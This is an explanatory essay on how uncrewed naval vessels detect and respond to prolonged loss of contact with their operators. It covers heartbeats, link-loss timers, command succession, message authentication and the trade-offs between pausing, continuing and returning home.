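# How Uncrewed Naval Vessels Should Behave When They Lose Contact with Their Operators for Days

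## Uncrewed vessels and why they lose contact

An uncrewed vessel is a surface or underwater craft with nobody aboard. Remote operators or onboard software steer it, or the two take turns. A 2013 study for the US Navy by RAND, an American research institute, traced the idea to a remote-controlled boat that Nikola Tesla tested in 1898. Such vessels were first used in war in 1944, when Germany sent remote-controlled boats full of explosives against Allied shipping.

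Navies now want to send uncrewed vessels across oceans for weeks at a time, and at those distances the connection to the operators will sometimes fail. A communication loss is a period in which a vessel and its operators cannot exchange messages, and a prolonged one lasts a day or more. The problem is milder for flying drones, because most of them run out of fuel within about a day and have to come down, while a ship can keep going for a month. Someone has to decide before the ship leaves port what it will do if nobody can reach it for that long.

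### The vessels

The uncrewed vessels most people have seen on video are small attack boats. The Ukrainian Magura V5, for example, is about five and a half metres long and carries explosives in its hull. Its published top speed is 42 knots (a knot is one nautical mile, or 1.85 kilometres, per hour), and its range is about 450 nautical miles at a cruising speed of 22 knots, which is less than a day of running. A boat like this cannot continue a task for a week, but it can float that long with the explosives still in it. TWZ's *Explosive-Packed Ukrainian Drone Boat Found 900 Miles Away In Turkey* describes a boat that did something similar after Ukraine lost control of it.

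*Navy Large Unmanned Surface and Undersea Vehicles* (O'Rourke, 2022), a report for Congress, gives the US Navy's definitions of medium and large surface vessels. A medium vessel is 45 to 190 feet long and displaces roughly 500 tons. A large one is 200 to 300 feet long, displaces 1,000 to 2,000 tons and might carry 16 to 32 missile tubes. The prototypes are smaller than the definition suggests. Seahawk, a three-hulled vessel that the American company Leidos built, displaces 145 long tons fully loaded. Its near twin, Sea Hunter, has a top speed of about 27 knots and a design range of 10,000 nautical miles at 12 knots, or about 35 days without refuelling.

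Underwater gliders are among the slowest uncrewed vessels. A glider can move without a propeller by making itself slightly heavier or lighter than the water, and its wings turn the sinking and rising into forward motion. The widely used Slocum glider averages about 0.7 knots and can stay out for months on lithium batteries, measuring temperature, salinity and sound. It surfaces every few hours to report.

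Large uncrewed submarines are about the size of a subway car. The American example is Boeing's Orca, which the Navy wants for covert minelaying, among other things. Boeing's figures for Orca's prototype, Echo Voyager, are a top speed of 8 knots and a range of 6,500 nautical miles. Covering that range at an economical 3 knots would take about 90 days, though the craft has to come up every couple of days to run its diesel generator and recharge.

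### Where the fleets stand in late 2026

When RAND reviewed the field in 2013, the US Navy had no uncrewed surface vessels in operational use. Progress after that was slow. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in *Robotic Autonomous Systems* (2026) that the Navy had worked on robotic systems for several decades with limited success in turning the research into acquisition programmes. Its examples of troubled efforts included the large uncrewed surface vessel and the large uncrewed submarine.

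The Navy has since changed what it is buying. It merged its medium and large surface programmes in 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), and then cancelled the merged competition. *Maritime Unmanned Surface Vessels*, a statement two Navy officials gave to a Senate subcommittee in April 2026, describes the replacement as an open market (Gassler and Trinque, 2026). Companies build medium vessels and show at sea that they work, and those that succeed become eligible for production contracts.

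Within months, on 29 September 2026, the Navy announced that it would buy 30 medium vessels (Ceder, 2026, *US Navy taps 3 firms to build MUSVs for around $40M*). *Navy to procure 30 robotic ships at an average cost of $40M* (Harper, 2026) reports that Galliano Marine Services, HII and Saronic Technologies will build ten each at an average of $40 million per vessel, with the first deliveries due before the end of September 2027. The sea tests behind the awards covered how well each vessel perceives its surroundings, whether it follows the international collision regulations, and whether it can complete a long mission. *US Navy plans 30 new medium unmanned surface vessels* (Naval Today, 2026) lists the same three items "among other things". The tests may also have covered behaviour without a link, but it is not on the published list.

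Two weeks later, on 14 October, the acting Navy secretary, Hung Cao, also announced a deployment. He said that the aircraft carrier Theodore Roosevelt and its escorts had deployed on 8 October with an uncrewed surface vessel, a first for any carrier strike group. Vincent (2026), in *US Navy deploys unmanned maritime drone to support carrier strike group*, asked several Navy spokespersons which vessel it was and got no answer. But according to Naval Today's *US Navy deploys USV with Carrier Strike Group for first time* (2026), Leidos had already confirmed on 8 September that Seahawk was operating alongside the group, which left San Diego late that month for the Middle East.

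Ukraine has less tonnage but far more combat experience. According to the Ukrainian Navy, its Sargan 3000 boats sank the Russian patrol ship Izumrud in July 2026 and had also beaten two Russian uncrewed boats in duels by mid-November (Zoria, 2026, *The drone boat type that sank Russian patrol ship Izumrud*). Russia uses such boats too. A NATO official said that three Russian sea drones sank the container ship Contship Jet off Bulgaria on 28 October (Cook, 2026, *Russian drones sank civilian ship on NATO’s doorstep, official says*). All 18 crew survived, partly because a French patrol aircraft had spotted the drones half an hour earlier.

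Vessels in the Black Sea, however, are never far from a coast. Shephard's *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?* quotes Admiral Daryl Caudle, the US Navy's most senior officer, who said in October that it is different "when you've got to go across 5,000nmi of Pacific". At Sea Hunter's 12 knots, that crossing takes more than 17 days.

### How the messages travel

The simplest link is line-of-sight radio, which is cheap and fast, but the curve of the Earth limits its range to a little beyond the horizon. With antenna heights h₁ and h₂ in metres, the range in kilometres is roughly 4.1 × (√h₁ + √h₂). A boat with its antenna 3 metres above the water can reach a ship's mast at 30 metres from about 30 kilometres away, or a relay aircraft at 3,000 metres from about 230 kilometres away. Line-of-sight radio is therefore not much use in the middle of the Pacific unless a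 friendly ship or aircraft stays close.

Satellites remove the horizon problem. The vessel sends its signal to a satellite, which relays it, directly or through other satellites, to a ground station and then to the operators, who may be on another continent. The navy then depends on equipment that it often does not own. American uncrewed boats have come to rely heavily on Starlink, SpaceX's network of close to 10,000 satellites in low orbit, because it is commercially available, cheap and fast enough to carry video.

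Under water, neither method works. Seawater absorbs ordinary radio within metres, so a submerged craft has to use sound. Acoustic modems have a range of a few kilometres in most conditions, at speeds similar to early dial-up. Sound travels about 1,500 metres a second in the sea, so a message to a craft 10 kilometres away and its reply take more than 13 seconds in total. RAND suggested using surface vessels as relays, which would communicate with the submarine by sonar or a physical cable and with the outside world by radio. Without a relay nearby, an uncrewed submarine is out of contact whenever it is submerged, which is most of its working life.

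### What can cut the link for days

The best-documented American case occurred in August 2025, when the Starlink satellite network went down worldwide while the US Navy was testing uncrewed boats off California. Two dozen boats lost their connection and bobbed in the water for almost an hour. Reuters found the episode in internal Navy documents, and Marine Link carried its account as *Starlink Outage Exposes Pentagon’s Growing Reliance on SpaceX* (2026).

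Ordinary satellite outages probably don't explain losses of contact that last for days. Starlink advertises average uptime of more than 99.9 percent, as Futurism's *Hefty Payload* notes, which means less than nine hours of downtime a year. Even if the real figure were three times that, it would total about a day a year, spread over separate outages. But that is a peacetime average, and it doesn't account for an enemy attacking the satellites or their ground stations, or for the owner cutting off service. Reuters has reported that Elon Musk unexpectedly switched off Starlink for Ukrainian troops during an attempt to retake territory. There is no technical limit on how long such a cutoff can last.

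Carrying more than one kind of link helps, but only to the extent that the links fail independently. Leidos says Seahawk can switch to other communication paths when the main one fails. In Navy tests in April 2025, Starlink struggled with the volume of data that several boats and flying drones needed at once, and the Navy's safety report also faulted the Silvus radios and the Viasat network system used in the same trials. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank in Washington, thinks the risk of relying on Starlink is still worth taking because the service is available nearly everywhere. That seems right for a test range, but the risk is harder to justify for an armed ship near a hostile coast.

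Jamming is the most likely cause there. A jammer drowns out the real signal by transmitting noise on the receiver's frequencies, and it can continue for as long as it has power and stays within range. On 5 June 2026, jamming brought a Ukrainian naval drone into the harbour of Constanța in Romania, a NATO country. Ukrinform's *Ukraine confirms naval drone reached Romania due to enemy EWs measures* reports the Ukrainian Navy's statement that Russian electronic warfare had broken its control of the boat, which ended up off the Romanian coast. The boat then exploded in the civilian part of the port. Nobody was hurt because the Romanian authorities had already cleared the area, according to Romania Insider's *Constanța Port drone explosion*. The Russian embassy denied any responsibility.

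The *Ukraine war situation update* (2026) from ACLED, a conflict-monitoring organisation, attributes the explosion to either a timer set before the mission or a remote trigger. A remote trigger would mean that someone could still get a signal to the boat. If the cause was a timer, it went off on schedule while the boat was somewhere its operators had not planned for it to be.

Equipment failure may well be a more common cause. Salt water gets into a connector, a wave carries off an antenna, or a generator stops. A fault that a crew could repair in two hours leaves an uncrewed vessel out of contact until another vessel arrives. Power failure is the worst of these because it can stop the engine as well as the radio, and the vessel then can't follow any written instructions about where to go next.

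Some vessels lose contact deliberately, either by submerging or through emission control, in which a vessel stops transmitting so that an enemy cannot find it by its signals. A vessel under emission control can often still receive, so operators may be able to send it orders without knowing whether they arrived. Emission control can last as long as the danger does. It is the only cause described here that operators know about beforehand and whose length they can plan.

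Finally, a vessel in perfect working order can lose contact because an enemy has sunk its controlling ship or knocked out its shore station. Gassler and Trinque told the Senate that crewed ships will assure command and control of the robotic ones "under the most challenging combat conditions". They also described the robotic vessels as a modern scouting force that would do reconnaissance, screening and harassment for the main fleet. These two plans conflict, because scouts are useful at a distance, where contact is hardest to maintain. The procedures for restoring contact need to settle who takes command after the controlling ship is lost.

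### The orders left aboard

Once the link is gone, a vessel has only the instructions its operators wrote beforehand. These are in its behaviour specification, a set of written rules, fixed before departure, for what the vessel does in each situation it may meet. The specification covers much more than lost contact, including which waters to avoid, how to pass other ships, and when to save fuel. An invented entry might read: *if no valid message has arrived for twelve hours, and fuel is above 40 percent, go to meeting point B.* The link-loss timer, a clock that starts at the last valid message, measures the twelve hours.

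When the timer runs out and no more specific rule applies, the vessel follows its default. There are three.

- **Pause**: the vessel stops its mission and holds position, drifts, anchors or rests on the seabed.
- **Continue**: the vessel carries on with the mission as last ordered.
- **Return**: the vessel abandons the mission and goes to a port or meeting point chosen in advance.

(The Constanța boat, if it did explode on a deadline, had a fourth option aboard. For a cheap boat whose whole purpose is to blow up, that is understandable. Nobody is likely to want it for a $40 million ship.)

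The "control triangle" in RAND's study helps show how much each default requires of a vessel's software. It relates three quantities: how well the vessel can manage by itself, how much dependable communication it has, and how complicated its mission and surroundings are. The more complicated the job, the more the vessel needs of the other two. When communication is lost, either the software has to be good enough to do the job alone or the job has to become simpler. Continue keeps the whole job and relies on the software. Pause leaves very little to do, though a drifting ship still has to stay out of other ships' way. Return drops the mission, but the vessel still has to navigate home. From 1,500 nautical miles out, at 12 knots, that takes more than five days.

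## How a vessel detects lost contact and restores it

A vessel can detect a failed link only from the absence of expected messages. The control station therefore sends a short message, called a heartbeat, at a fixed interval (say, every ten seconds), even when there are no orders to send.

### Heartbeats

Small messages like these are rarely lost over water. In *Assessing Communications Equipment Performance for Reliable USV Teleoperation and Autonomy*, Saglam, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) put a common military radio on a boat off Norfolk, Virginia, and tested its link to the shore at 14 distances out to 7 miles. At the data rates typical of heartbeats and commands, the link dropped about 0.002 percent of packets at every distance. If losses were independent, a vessel expecting a heartbeat every ten seconds would miss three in a row about once in 40 million years.

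Losses aren't independent, though. At 7 miles, a large cargo ship briefly blocked the line of sight, and losses at a higher data rate rose to nearly 5 percent. Each run lasted 20 seconds, with the boat stationary and the weather calm, so the tests can't show how often a link fails for an hour.

A heartbeat from the station proves only that the vessel can receive. To show that the station is also receiving the vessel's reports, each heartbeat can carry the number of the last report it received. The vessel also has to check that each heartbeat is genuine. Otherwise an enemy could jam the real link and broadcast false heartbeats, and the vessel would wait indefinitely for orders instead of starting its default behavior.

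The computer that runs the link-loss timer can fail too. The sample mission file in Teledyne Webb Research's *Slocum G2 Glider Operators Training Guide* (2012) includes a watchdog, a timer that the glider's software must keep resetting. If the software doesn't reset it for 13.5 hours, the glider aborts its mission.

### Five operating states

The nearest thing to a published model comes from aviation. *Annex 10, Volume VI* (2021), a set of rules from the UN's aviation agency, ICAO, defines three states for a drone: a normal state, a "decision" state while an interruption is still short, and a lost state once the interruption exceeds a set time. The UN's shipping agency, IMO, adopted the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* in May 2026. The code is voluntary and excludes warships, but it adds a useful category, the degraded state, for a ship that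 has lost some function and can still operate within its limits.

A naval vessel could combine the two in five states. The times below are invented.

| From | To | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Connected | Degraded | Three heartbeats in a row fail to arrive on the main link |
| Degraded | Connected | The main link or an adequate backup carries heartbeats steadily for two minutes |
| Degraded | Lost | The vessel has tried every link and received no valid message for five minutes |
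| Lost | Connected | Heartbeats return, and hold for two minutes, before the link-loss timer runs out |
| Lost | Default running | The link-loss timer runs out |
| Default running | Contact restored | A genuine, current message arrives from an authorised station |
| Contact restored | Connected | An operator has the vessel's report and gives it an order |
| Contact restored | Default running | The link fails again before an operator gives an order |

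The two-minute requirement stops a flickering link from flipping the vessel between states every few seconds.

In the degraded state, the vessel tries its backup links. The Australian Department of Defence's *Australian Naval Classification Rules* (2024) call for large uncrewed surface vessels to have at least two independent ways of sending distress alerts to shore, each on a different radio service. The vessel can also send less data. IMO wants each ship to have a preset ranking of its data so that the important messages get through when capacity falls. Under such a ranking, a naval vessel would stop sending video long before it stopped sending heartbeats.

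IMO also says that a ship should be able to notify its remote operators when it enters a fallback state, which is the lowest-risk condition practicable when it can't operate normally. A vessel that has lost contact can transmit this notice but can't confirm that anyone received it, and near an enemy the transmission may reveal its position.

### How long to wait

The link-loss timer has to be long enough that brief interruptions don't trigger it, and short enough that the vessel doesn't spend hours following orders its operators would have changed. Saglam and colleagues report that designers still set these timeouts largely by rule of thumb.

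Suppose a link drops five times a day for two minutes on average, and outage lengths follow an exponential distribution. The chance that an outage lasts longer than *t* minutes is then e^(−t/2), and the expected number of false alarms per day is five times that. With a 10-minute timer, the chance is 0.67 percent per outage, which gives a false alarm about once in 30 days. With a 30-minute timer, it is about once in 1,800 years, but a vessel moving at 12 knots covers 6 nautical miles before its default behavior starts, instead of 2.

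These figures strongly favor 30 minutes, but they depend on the exponential distribution, which makes long outages extremely rare. It also implies that an outage that has already lasted 20 minutes is as likely to end in the next minute as one that has just begun. In practice, the longer outage is usually less likely to end in the next minute, because it probably has a cause that won't clear by itself, such as a broken antenna or a jammer.

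A small share of much longer outages is enough to make the calculation badly wrong. If 99 outages in 100 are as before and the hundredth comes from a second group that lasts an hour on average, the overall average rises only from 2 minutes to about 2.6. An engineer looking at a month of records could easily miss that change. Yet the 30-minute timer now trips about once every 33 days, and the 10-minute timer about once every 13 days.

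Outages also cluster. A storm or a jammer can cause a month's worth in one day, and a shared network can fail for a whole fleet. The Starlink failure of August 2025 lasted almost an hour, so a 30-minute timer would have run out on all two dozen boats at about the same moment. A calculation that treats each boat's outages as independent would put the chance of this near zero.

Clustering can also hide a real loss of contact. If one heartbeat gets through every 20 minutes, a 30-minute timer never runs out, even though no operator could steer the vessel over such a link. The software therefore needs to track the share of heartbeats that arrive as well as the time since the last one.

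Melon Robotics, in an anonymous online guide for engineers, gives 60 to 300 seconds as a typical timeout for long-range underwater craft. That suits a survey craft whose support ship is waiting above it. On a warship in mid-ocean, it would let an enemy trigger the default behavior with five minutes of jamming. A specification can partly avoid this problem by using several thresholds. The vessel might stop whatever needs close supervision after ten minutes of silence, and turn for home only after twelve hours.

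### Working out why the link is silent

Planned silence is the easiest kind to recognise, because the vessel carries the plan. A submerged craft should count missed scheduled contacts rather than the minutes since its last message. A mission script from MBARI, an oceanographic institute in California, has an underwater craft surface at set intervals and try to communicate for up to 30 minutes. If that fails, the craft takes another satellite position fix and dives again. Other craft surface after a period without contact. When a Rutgers University glider surfaced on 3 December 2020, the log published by Rutgers (2020) recorded the reason as "no comms for a while".

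For a surface vessel under emission control, the shore station can broadcast heartbeats at agreed times. The vessel doesn't reply, but if it misses a broadcast, it can infer that something other than the planned silence has interrupted contact. Its operators, however, can't tell whether the vessel is following orders or has sunk until its next scheduled report is due.

To separate a fault from jamming, the vessel can start by testing itself. It can feed a test signal from its transmitter into its own receiver, check that the radio draws the normal amount of power, and try a second link that uses a different antenna and frequency. It can also measure the background noise:

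- A broken antenna or cable usually makes the receiver unusually quiet.
- An outage at the satellite company leaves normal background noise with no signal in it.
- A jammer nearby raises the noise, often across a whole band, and satellite navigation may fail at the same time.

These clues are not conclusive, because jamming and innocent faults can produce the same ones. A faulty amplifier or another ship's radar can create noise, as a jammer does. A jammer can also target the satellite's receiver instead of the vessel's. The vessel would then measure normal background noise while its messages failed to get through, much as it would if the satellite company had an outage. Even people with full access to the equipment can't always identify the cause right away. Marine Link reports that the Navy had repeated Starlink dropouts in the weeks before the August failure, and that their causes were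 not immediately clear.

The vessel can't tell from silence whether the controlling ship is afloat, whether a war has started or ended, or when the link will return. Melon Robotics rightly concludes that the response to lost contact has to be safe whatever the cause. Diagnosing the cause is still worthwhile because it can guide the search for a link. If the evidence points to a jammer, moving away may help, and if it points to a dead radio, the vessel can stop wasting power on that radio. But a guess about the cause is too weak a basis for anything dangerous, because a vessel programmed to assume hostilities when jammed could mistake a faulty amplifier for jamming and start a conflict.

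### If the controlling ship is sunk

Civilian rules only partly answer Shephard's question about who takes over when the controlling ship is lost. ICAO allows a handover between control stations only if the receiving station can confirm that its link to the aircraft is good enough. IMO says that two places must never be able to control the ship at the same time, and that both the ship and the operations centre must clearly show which place has control. It also calls for transfers to work during an emergency at the operations centre. However, an orderly handover needs someone at the old station to take part, which is impossible if the controlling ship has sunk.

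Before departure, the navy has to write the order in which command passes into the behaviour specification. The list might run from the controlling ship to a second ship in the group and then to a headquarters ashore. The vessel would refuse orders from the second ship until the first had been silent for, say, six hours. After that, it would obey the second ship and refuse the first ship's orders until the second handed control back. The vessel needs this last rule because it can't distinguish a sunk ship from a jammed one, and a jammed ship will start giving orders again when it comes back on the air.

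Six hours may be far too long in a battle, so a senior commander could hold a separate key that transfers control at once. The same key would deal with a worse case, in which the enemy captures the controlling ship with its codes intact. The captured ship could then keep sending valid orders, so silence would never trigger the succession.

The successor also needs to know what the vessel was doing. IMO requires that stations be able to transfer and synchronise all the necessary information. In wartime this has to happen continuously, because a station's data can't be copied after its ship sinks. If no successor can reach the vessel, it follows its default, which is in effect a final order from the people who approved the specification.

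### Restoring contact

When a message finally arrives, the vessel has to check that it is genuine. ICAO's standard for aircraft requires a system that lets the aircraft ensure "unambiguously and at any time" that an authorised station controls it. The usual method is a digital signature. The station uses a secret key to compute a code from the text of the order, and the vessel checks the code with a second, public key. If anyone alters one character, the check fails. Because the vessel carries only the public key, an enemy who captures the vessel can't use that key to forge orders to the rest of the fleet.

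A signature doesn't stop an enemy from recording a genuine order and sending it again later. The simple protection against such a replay is to give each order a serial number. The vessel stores the highest number it has accepted and refuses any order whose number isn't higher.

But an old order can still pass both checks, and long silences make this problem worse. Suppose headquarters sends order 41 on Monday, and the enemy records it while jamming the vessel. On Saturday the enemy stops jamming and transmits the recording. The signature is genuine and the vessel has never received order 41, so the order passes both checks five days late. A time stamp would show that the order is old, and ICAO requires time stamps for managing the sequence of messages. The vessel's clock needs to be only roughly right, and even a cheap quartz clock that drifts by 20 parts per million gains or loses less than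 two seconds a day.

For a stronger check, the vessel can send a random number it has never used before and accept only a signed reply that contains it. No old recording can include that number. This check requires the vessel to transmit, so under emission control it must use time stamps instead.

Next the vessel reports what it did while out of contact. The link may last only a few minutes, so the first message should cover only position, fuel, damage, which default is running and anything else a commander must know at once. The full log can follow. IMO calls for logs detailed enough to reconstruct everything the ship did, including its automated decisions, and sets a minimum storage period of 30 days. That is slightly too short for a vessel like Sea Hunter, which can cruise for about 35 days. ICAO's rule is better because its 30 days start when the flight ends. ICAO also requires station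 staff to record each lost link, including the time, the aircraft's location and, where practicable, the probable cause.

The last step is to decide what may start again. In ICAO's scheme, a short interruption can end by itself, but once the aircraft enters the lost state, a remote pilot must act before it returns to normal. The *Parameter Reference Manual* for the Seaglider, an underwater glider, describes a simple version of this rule. After a "quit" command, the glider stays at the surface, calls in at intervals, and starts a new dive only when it receives "resume".

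A warship needs finer distinctions than a glider after regaining contact. Collision avoidance, pumps and fire protection never stopped, so they need no permission. The vessel can safely resume routine reporting by itself. An operator should confirm the mission before it resumes, because its purpose may have disappeared during the silence. Turning on a radar can reveal the vessel, and entering a restricted area can cause a diplomatic incident, so each should need its own order. Weapons should also need their own order, never just a general "resume", because there may have been a ceasefire since the vessel last had contact.

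Getting fresh permission takes time, and a vessel that surfaces for two minutes may have to dive again before anyone has read its report. Operators can shorten the delay by preparing the likely orders in advance. Mass reconnections are harder to manage, because if two dozen boats come back within the same minute, a tired operator will be tempted to select them all and press "resume" without reading each report.

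## Pause, continue or return

When operators regain contact, they must deal with whatever the vessel did in the meantime, which depends mostly on whether its default is to pause, continue or return. There are good reasons for each default, but any of them can lead to losing the ship.

### Pause

The case for pausing is that anything new a vessel does without current information is risky. A stopped vessel won't sail into a newly laid minefield. If the link comes back after an hour, the mission has lost an hour. If the link stays down, a recovery crew knows where to start looking.

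*Model Checking for Decision Making System of Long Endurance Unmanned Surface Vehicle* (2021) describes a boat that keeps station by default if it loses its signal while following a path. It uses its engine to stay in one place until the signal returns. The researchers checked this rule with a program that searches a simplified model of the boat for any state that would break the rule.

But a boat that stops to wait for the signal may never get it back if it is within a jammer's range. If it kept moving in almost any direction, it would eventually get out.

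Keeping station also uses energy, and a vessel that runs out of energy drifts. In a 1-knot current, it drifts 72 nautical miles in three days, which can be enough to reach a reef, a shipping lane or another country's waters. Anchoring helps only near coasts, because most of the ocean is thousands of metres deep. A stationary ship also obstructs traffic and is easy to board and tow away. Melon Robotics sensibly argues that a vessel should hold position only for a limited time and then switch to a second behaviour.

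*A Red Teaming Framework for Securing AI in Maritime Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes the same dilemma for C-Enduro, an experimental boat of the Royal Navy and a marine station in Plymouth. When its satellite link fails, the boat can drift with the wind and tide, or carry on with nobody in control and risk a collision or grounding. Its designers chose to let a computer-vision program take over while the link is down and continue the mission if conditions allow.

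### Continue

For centuries, navies expected ships to continue their missions without contact. Before radio, a captain sailed with written orders and was expected to carry on even if he heard nothing for months. Software lacks a captain's judgement, but plenty of naval work needs little of it. A seabed survey, for example, is just as useful a few days later, and a submarine that paused every time it lost contact would get little done.

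The military argument is stronger. If vessels stop their missions when they lose contact, an enemy can stop them with a jammer, which costs far less than a torpedo. One transmitter could halt every vessel within range without sinking any, and the enemy could deny having attacked. Vessels that continue their missions deprive the enemy of most of this advantage.

A vessel that continues its mission after losing contact still loses some of its usefulness, because its operators can't redirect it. How much this matters depends on the job. A scout that can't report is of no use until it reconnects, so continuing does little to preserve the value of its mission. A supply carrier or a decoy loses much less.

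The main weakness of continuing is that the vessel acts on old information. The war may have ended, or the destination may have fallen to the enemy. An order to follow a particular ship can be out of date within hours, while an order to map a trench may be good for a year, so permissions need expiry times that fit the task. Continuing is also a poor response when an equipment fault caused the loss of contact, because the fault may spread. For example, seawater in the radio compartment may later reach the steering.

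### Return

Returning home gives up the mission to save the ship, which is often worthwhile when a ship costs $40 million. It also tends to restore contact, because the vessel gets closer to friendly ships, shore radios and people who can replace a broken antenna. And it limits how long the operators are left uncertain about what has happened to the vessel. A vessel 500 nautical miles out should be back in about 42 hours at 12 knots, so if it hasn't appeared after three days, something worse than a broken radio has probably happened.

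A vessel that must always be able to get home alone has to keep fuel in reserve, which shortens its time on station. A vessel with Sea Hunter's design range of 10,000 nautical miles, working 3,000 miles from base, has 7,000 miles' worth of fuel to use on station if it can count on refuelling at sea. That lasts about 24 days at 12 knots. If it must keep 3,000 miles' worth for the return, its time on station falls to about 14 days, before any margin for bad weather. The reserve shortens every voyage's time on station, even when the link never fails.

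The return route is also predictable. Anyone who knows the vessel's position and home port can wait along the line between them. A few detours make an ambush harder but use more fuel.

A returning vessel may also lead the enemy to its base. This worry is overdone for a large port such as San Diego, whose location is well known, but it is much more serious when the vessel is heading for a secret meeting point with a supply ship. To avoid revealing the meeting point, the vessel can wait in an empty patch of sea a day's sailing away until someone contacts it.

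The navy also has to make sure its own harbour defences can recognise the vessel, because in wartime an uncrewed craft that approaches a port without answering its radio looks like an attack.

### Aircraft go home, if they can find it

Uncrewed aircraft have had lost-link procedures for decades, and regulators have mainly wanted other people to be able to predict what the aircraft will do. The FAA's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Lost Link* (2016), a notice from the US aviation regulator, requires a procedure to include at least a route, points to circle, altitudes, communication procedures, and places to end the flight deliberately if recovery isn't feasible. The drone's transponder can broadcast the code 7400, and the air traffic controller who sees it looks up the procedure for that aircraft. In 2017 the FAA moved the text into its standing orders for controllers.

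*Initial Assessment of Lost Command and Control Link Procedures*, by Sakakeeny, Thipphavong and colleagues, describes newer guidance for large drones that divides the response to a lost link into stages. The aircraft generally keeps flying its current route at first, so that controllers can notice the problem and move other traffic out of the way. It then diverts, circles, or carries on and lands. A 2020 proposal to an ICAO panel would have a drone declare the link lost after 30 seconds near an airport and four minutes elsewhere.

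Like uncrewed aircraft, ships could behave predictably at first, but they have no equivalent of an air traffic controller. In mid-ocean, nobody can clear other traffic out of the way or look up what a vessel that has lost contact will do.

The best-known dispute about a return default concerns the RQ-170, an American stealth drone that Iran captured almost intact in December 2011. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer*, an unnamed engineer said that Iranian specialists first jammed the drone's communications, because that way "you force the bird into autopilot". The engineer said they then sent false GPS signals, which made the drone land in Iran as if it were at its home base in Afghanistan. The engineer blamed the damage to its underside on a difference of a few metres in altitude between the landing site and the base.

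US officials suspected a malfunction. According to Dawn (2011), one of their main reasons was that the drone's software would fly it back to base if the link failed, and it hadn't returned. But the Iranian engineer's account relies on the same default. The officials' inference holds only if nobody interfered with the drone's navigation on the way home.

Other reasons for doubt are stronger. The Aviationist's *Infographic* (2011) objected that the lost-link procedure doesn't include landing at the home base without a pilot, in which case false positions alone wouldn't have produced a gentle landing. Other sceptics pointed out that the RQ-170 steers mainly by inertial navigation, which measures the aircraft's own movements and needs no outside signal. The law professor Jack Goldsmith also disbelieved the story, and in *Iran Hijacked U.S. Drone?* (2011) quoted an unnamed American official who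 called it "ludicrous". But Robert Densmore, a former US Navy electronic warfare specialist, told the Monitor that sending a drone off course through its GPS was "certainly possible".

The guided landing is hard to believe without more evidence. The first step, triggering the default by jamming the link, needs no such evidence, because the jamming only has to outlast the timer. Doubts about the landing also don't apply to a ship, since an enemy would only have to divert it to where a patrol boat could reach it. A vessel that returns by satellite navigation alone therefore takes a large risk, because whoever jammed its link may well be able to interfere with its navigation too.

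### Research submarines go up

A research submarine's usual emergency response in the open ocean is even simpler. It drops a weight and tries to surface, according to *Improving the Modularity of AUV Control Systems using Behaviour Trees* (2018). Its radio works at the surface, and the ship that launched it can pick it up there.

Under an ice shelf, an emergency ascent pins the craft against ice that may be hundreds of metres thick. In 2005 the British submarine Autosub2 was lost under the Fimbulisen, an ice shelf in Antarctica. The board of inquiry couldn't examine the wreck, so it estimated how likely each failure was. According to *Report of the inquiry into the loss of Autosub2 under the Fimbulisen* (Strutt, 2006), an abort command, which would have sent the submarine up against the ice, was as likely to have caused the loss as a power failure.

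The National Oceanography Centre's *The Story of Autosub* adds that a beacon gave the team the submarine's exact location, but they still had to abandon it. One of the main attractions of Pause is knowing where a vessel has stopped, which is of very little use if nobody can get there.

A vessel may also fail to reach an agreed meeting point. The research submarine Ran didn't surface at its meeting point after the last planned mission of an Antarctic cruise. The International Thwaites Glacier Collaboration, which used it, searched with acoustic instruments, a helicopter and drones, and concluded that Ran is very likely still under the Dotson Ice Shelf.

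*Exploring Under The ice (& Keeping your AUV in one piece)*, in Marine Technology News, gives one manufacturer's answer. The safest way for a craft to leave unfamiliar ice may be the way it came in, even if a shorter route exists, because it has already got through there once. Enemy patrol boats overhead have much the same effect on a naval submarine as ice, since it risks capture if it surfaces. Retracing its route is a reasonable alternative to surfacing if the enemy hasn't been following it.

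### Cars that brake

Many projects have assumed that a remotely driven car should stop when it loses its connection. In *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving*, Brettin, Braun and colleagues (2025) tested whether stopping is safe for the driver behind. They took about 186,000 starting scenes from drone recordings of a straight city road, each with one vehicle following another. In each scene, they simulated the front vehicle losing its connection and braking to a stop. They varied the reaction time of the driver behind and used two models of how that driver brakes.

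If the driver took one second to react, 8 to 9 percent of the scenes ended in a collision. At two seconds, 49 percent did with one model and 73 percent with the other. When the front car braked half as hard, the two-second figures fell to 19 and 35 percent, but taking longer to stop also makes the front car more likely to hit something ahead.

These figures are shares of the chosen scenes and don't predict how often real cars would crash, as Brettin and colleagues stress. They don't apply to ships either, because few ships sail a car's length apart and a large one needs minutes to stop. But the collisions happen because the driver behind can't see that the car ahead has lost its connection and doesn't expect it to stop. The same could happen at sea in a convoy, or in a narrow strait with a tanker astern.

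In a follow-up paper, *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026) propose allowing remote driving only where the vehicle can reach a condition of minimal risk by itself. They argue that nobody can guarantee a network well enough to choose operating areas by its quality, as companies now tend to do. Navies could adopt the rule almost word for word. Under it, a vessel whose default is to pause shouldn't enter a busy shipping lane, however good its satellite link is at the time.

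### Putting numbers on the choice

Precedents from other fields don't provide a way to rank the defaults for a particular voyage, but anyone willing to assign a probability and a severity to each outcome can rank them by expected loss. All the numbers that follow are invented.

A $40 million uncrewed vessel is carrying supplies to an island garrison 3,000 nautical miles away. It is 500 miles out when it loses contact for more than a day. The costs, in millions of dollars, include damage, recovery, and the harm to the garrison from late or missing supplies.

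| Cause of the silence | Probability | Pause | Continue | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment fault | 70% | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| Satellite outage | 15% | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Jamming before an attack | 10% | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| Operators killed | 5% | 20 | 15 | 8 |
| **Expected cost** | | **8.5** | **7.5** | **5.95** |

Returning does the least harm after an equipment fault, because the vessel reaches a repair yard in two days instead of sailing another 2,500 miles with the fault. In a satellite outage, turning back wastes the voyage, since the outage would have ended by itself. If contact is lost just before an attack, the enemy can easily capture a vessel that pauses, and one that turns back leaves the garrison without supplies just when it needs them. If the operators are dead, the vessel's orders may be badly out of date, and returning brings it to someone who can write new ones.

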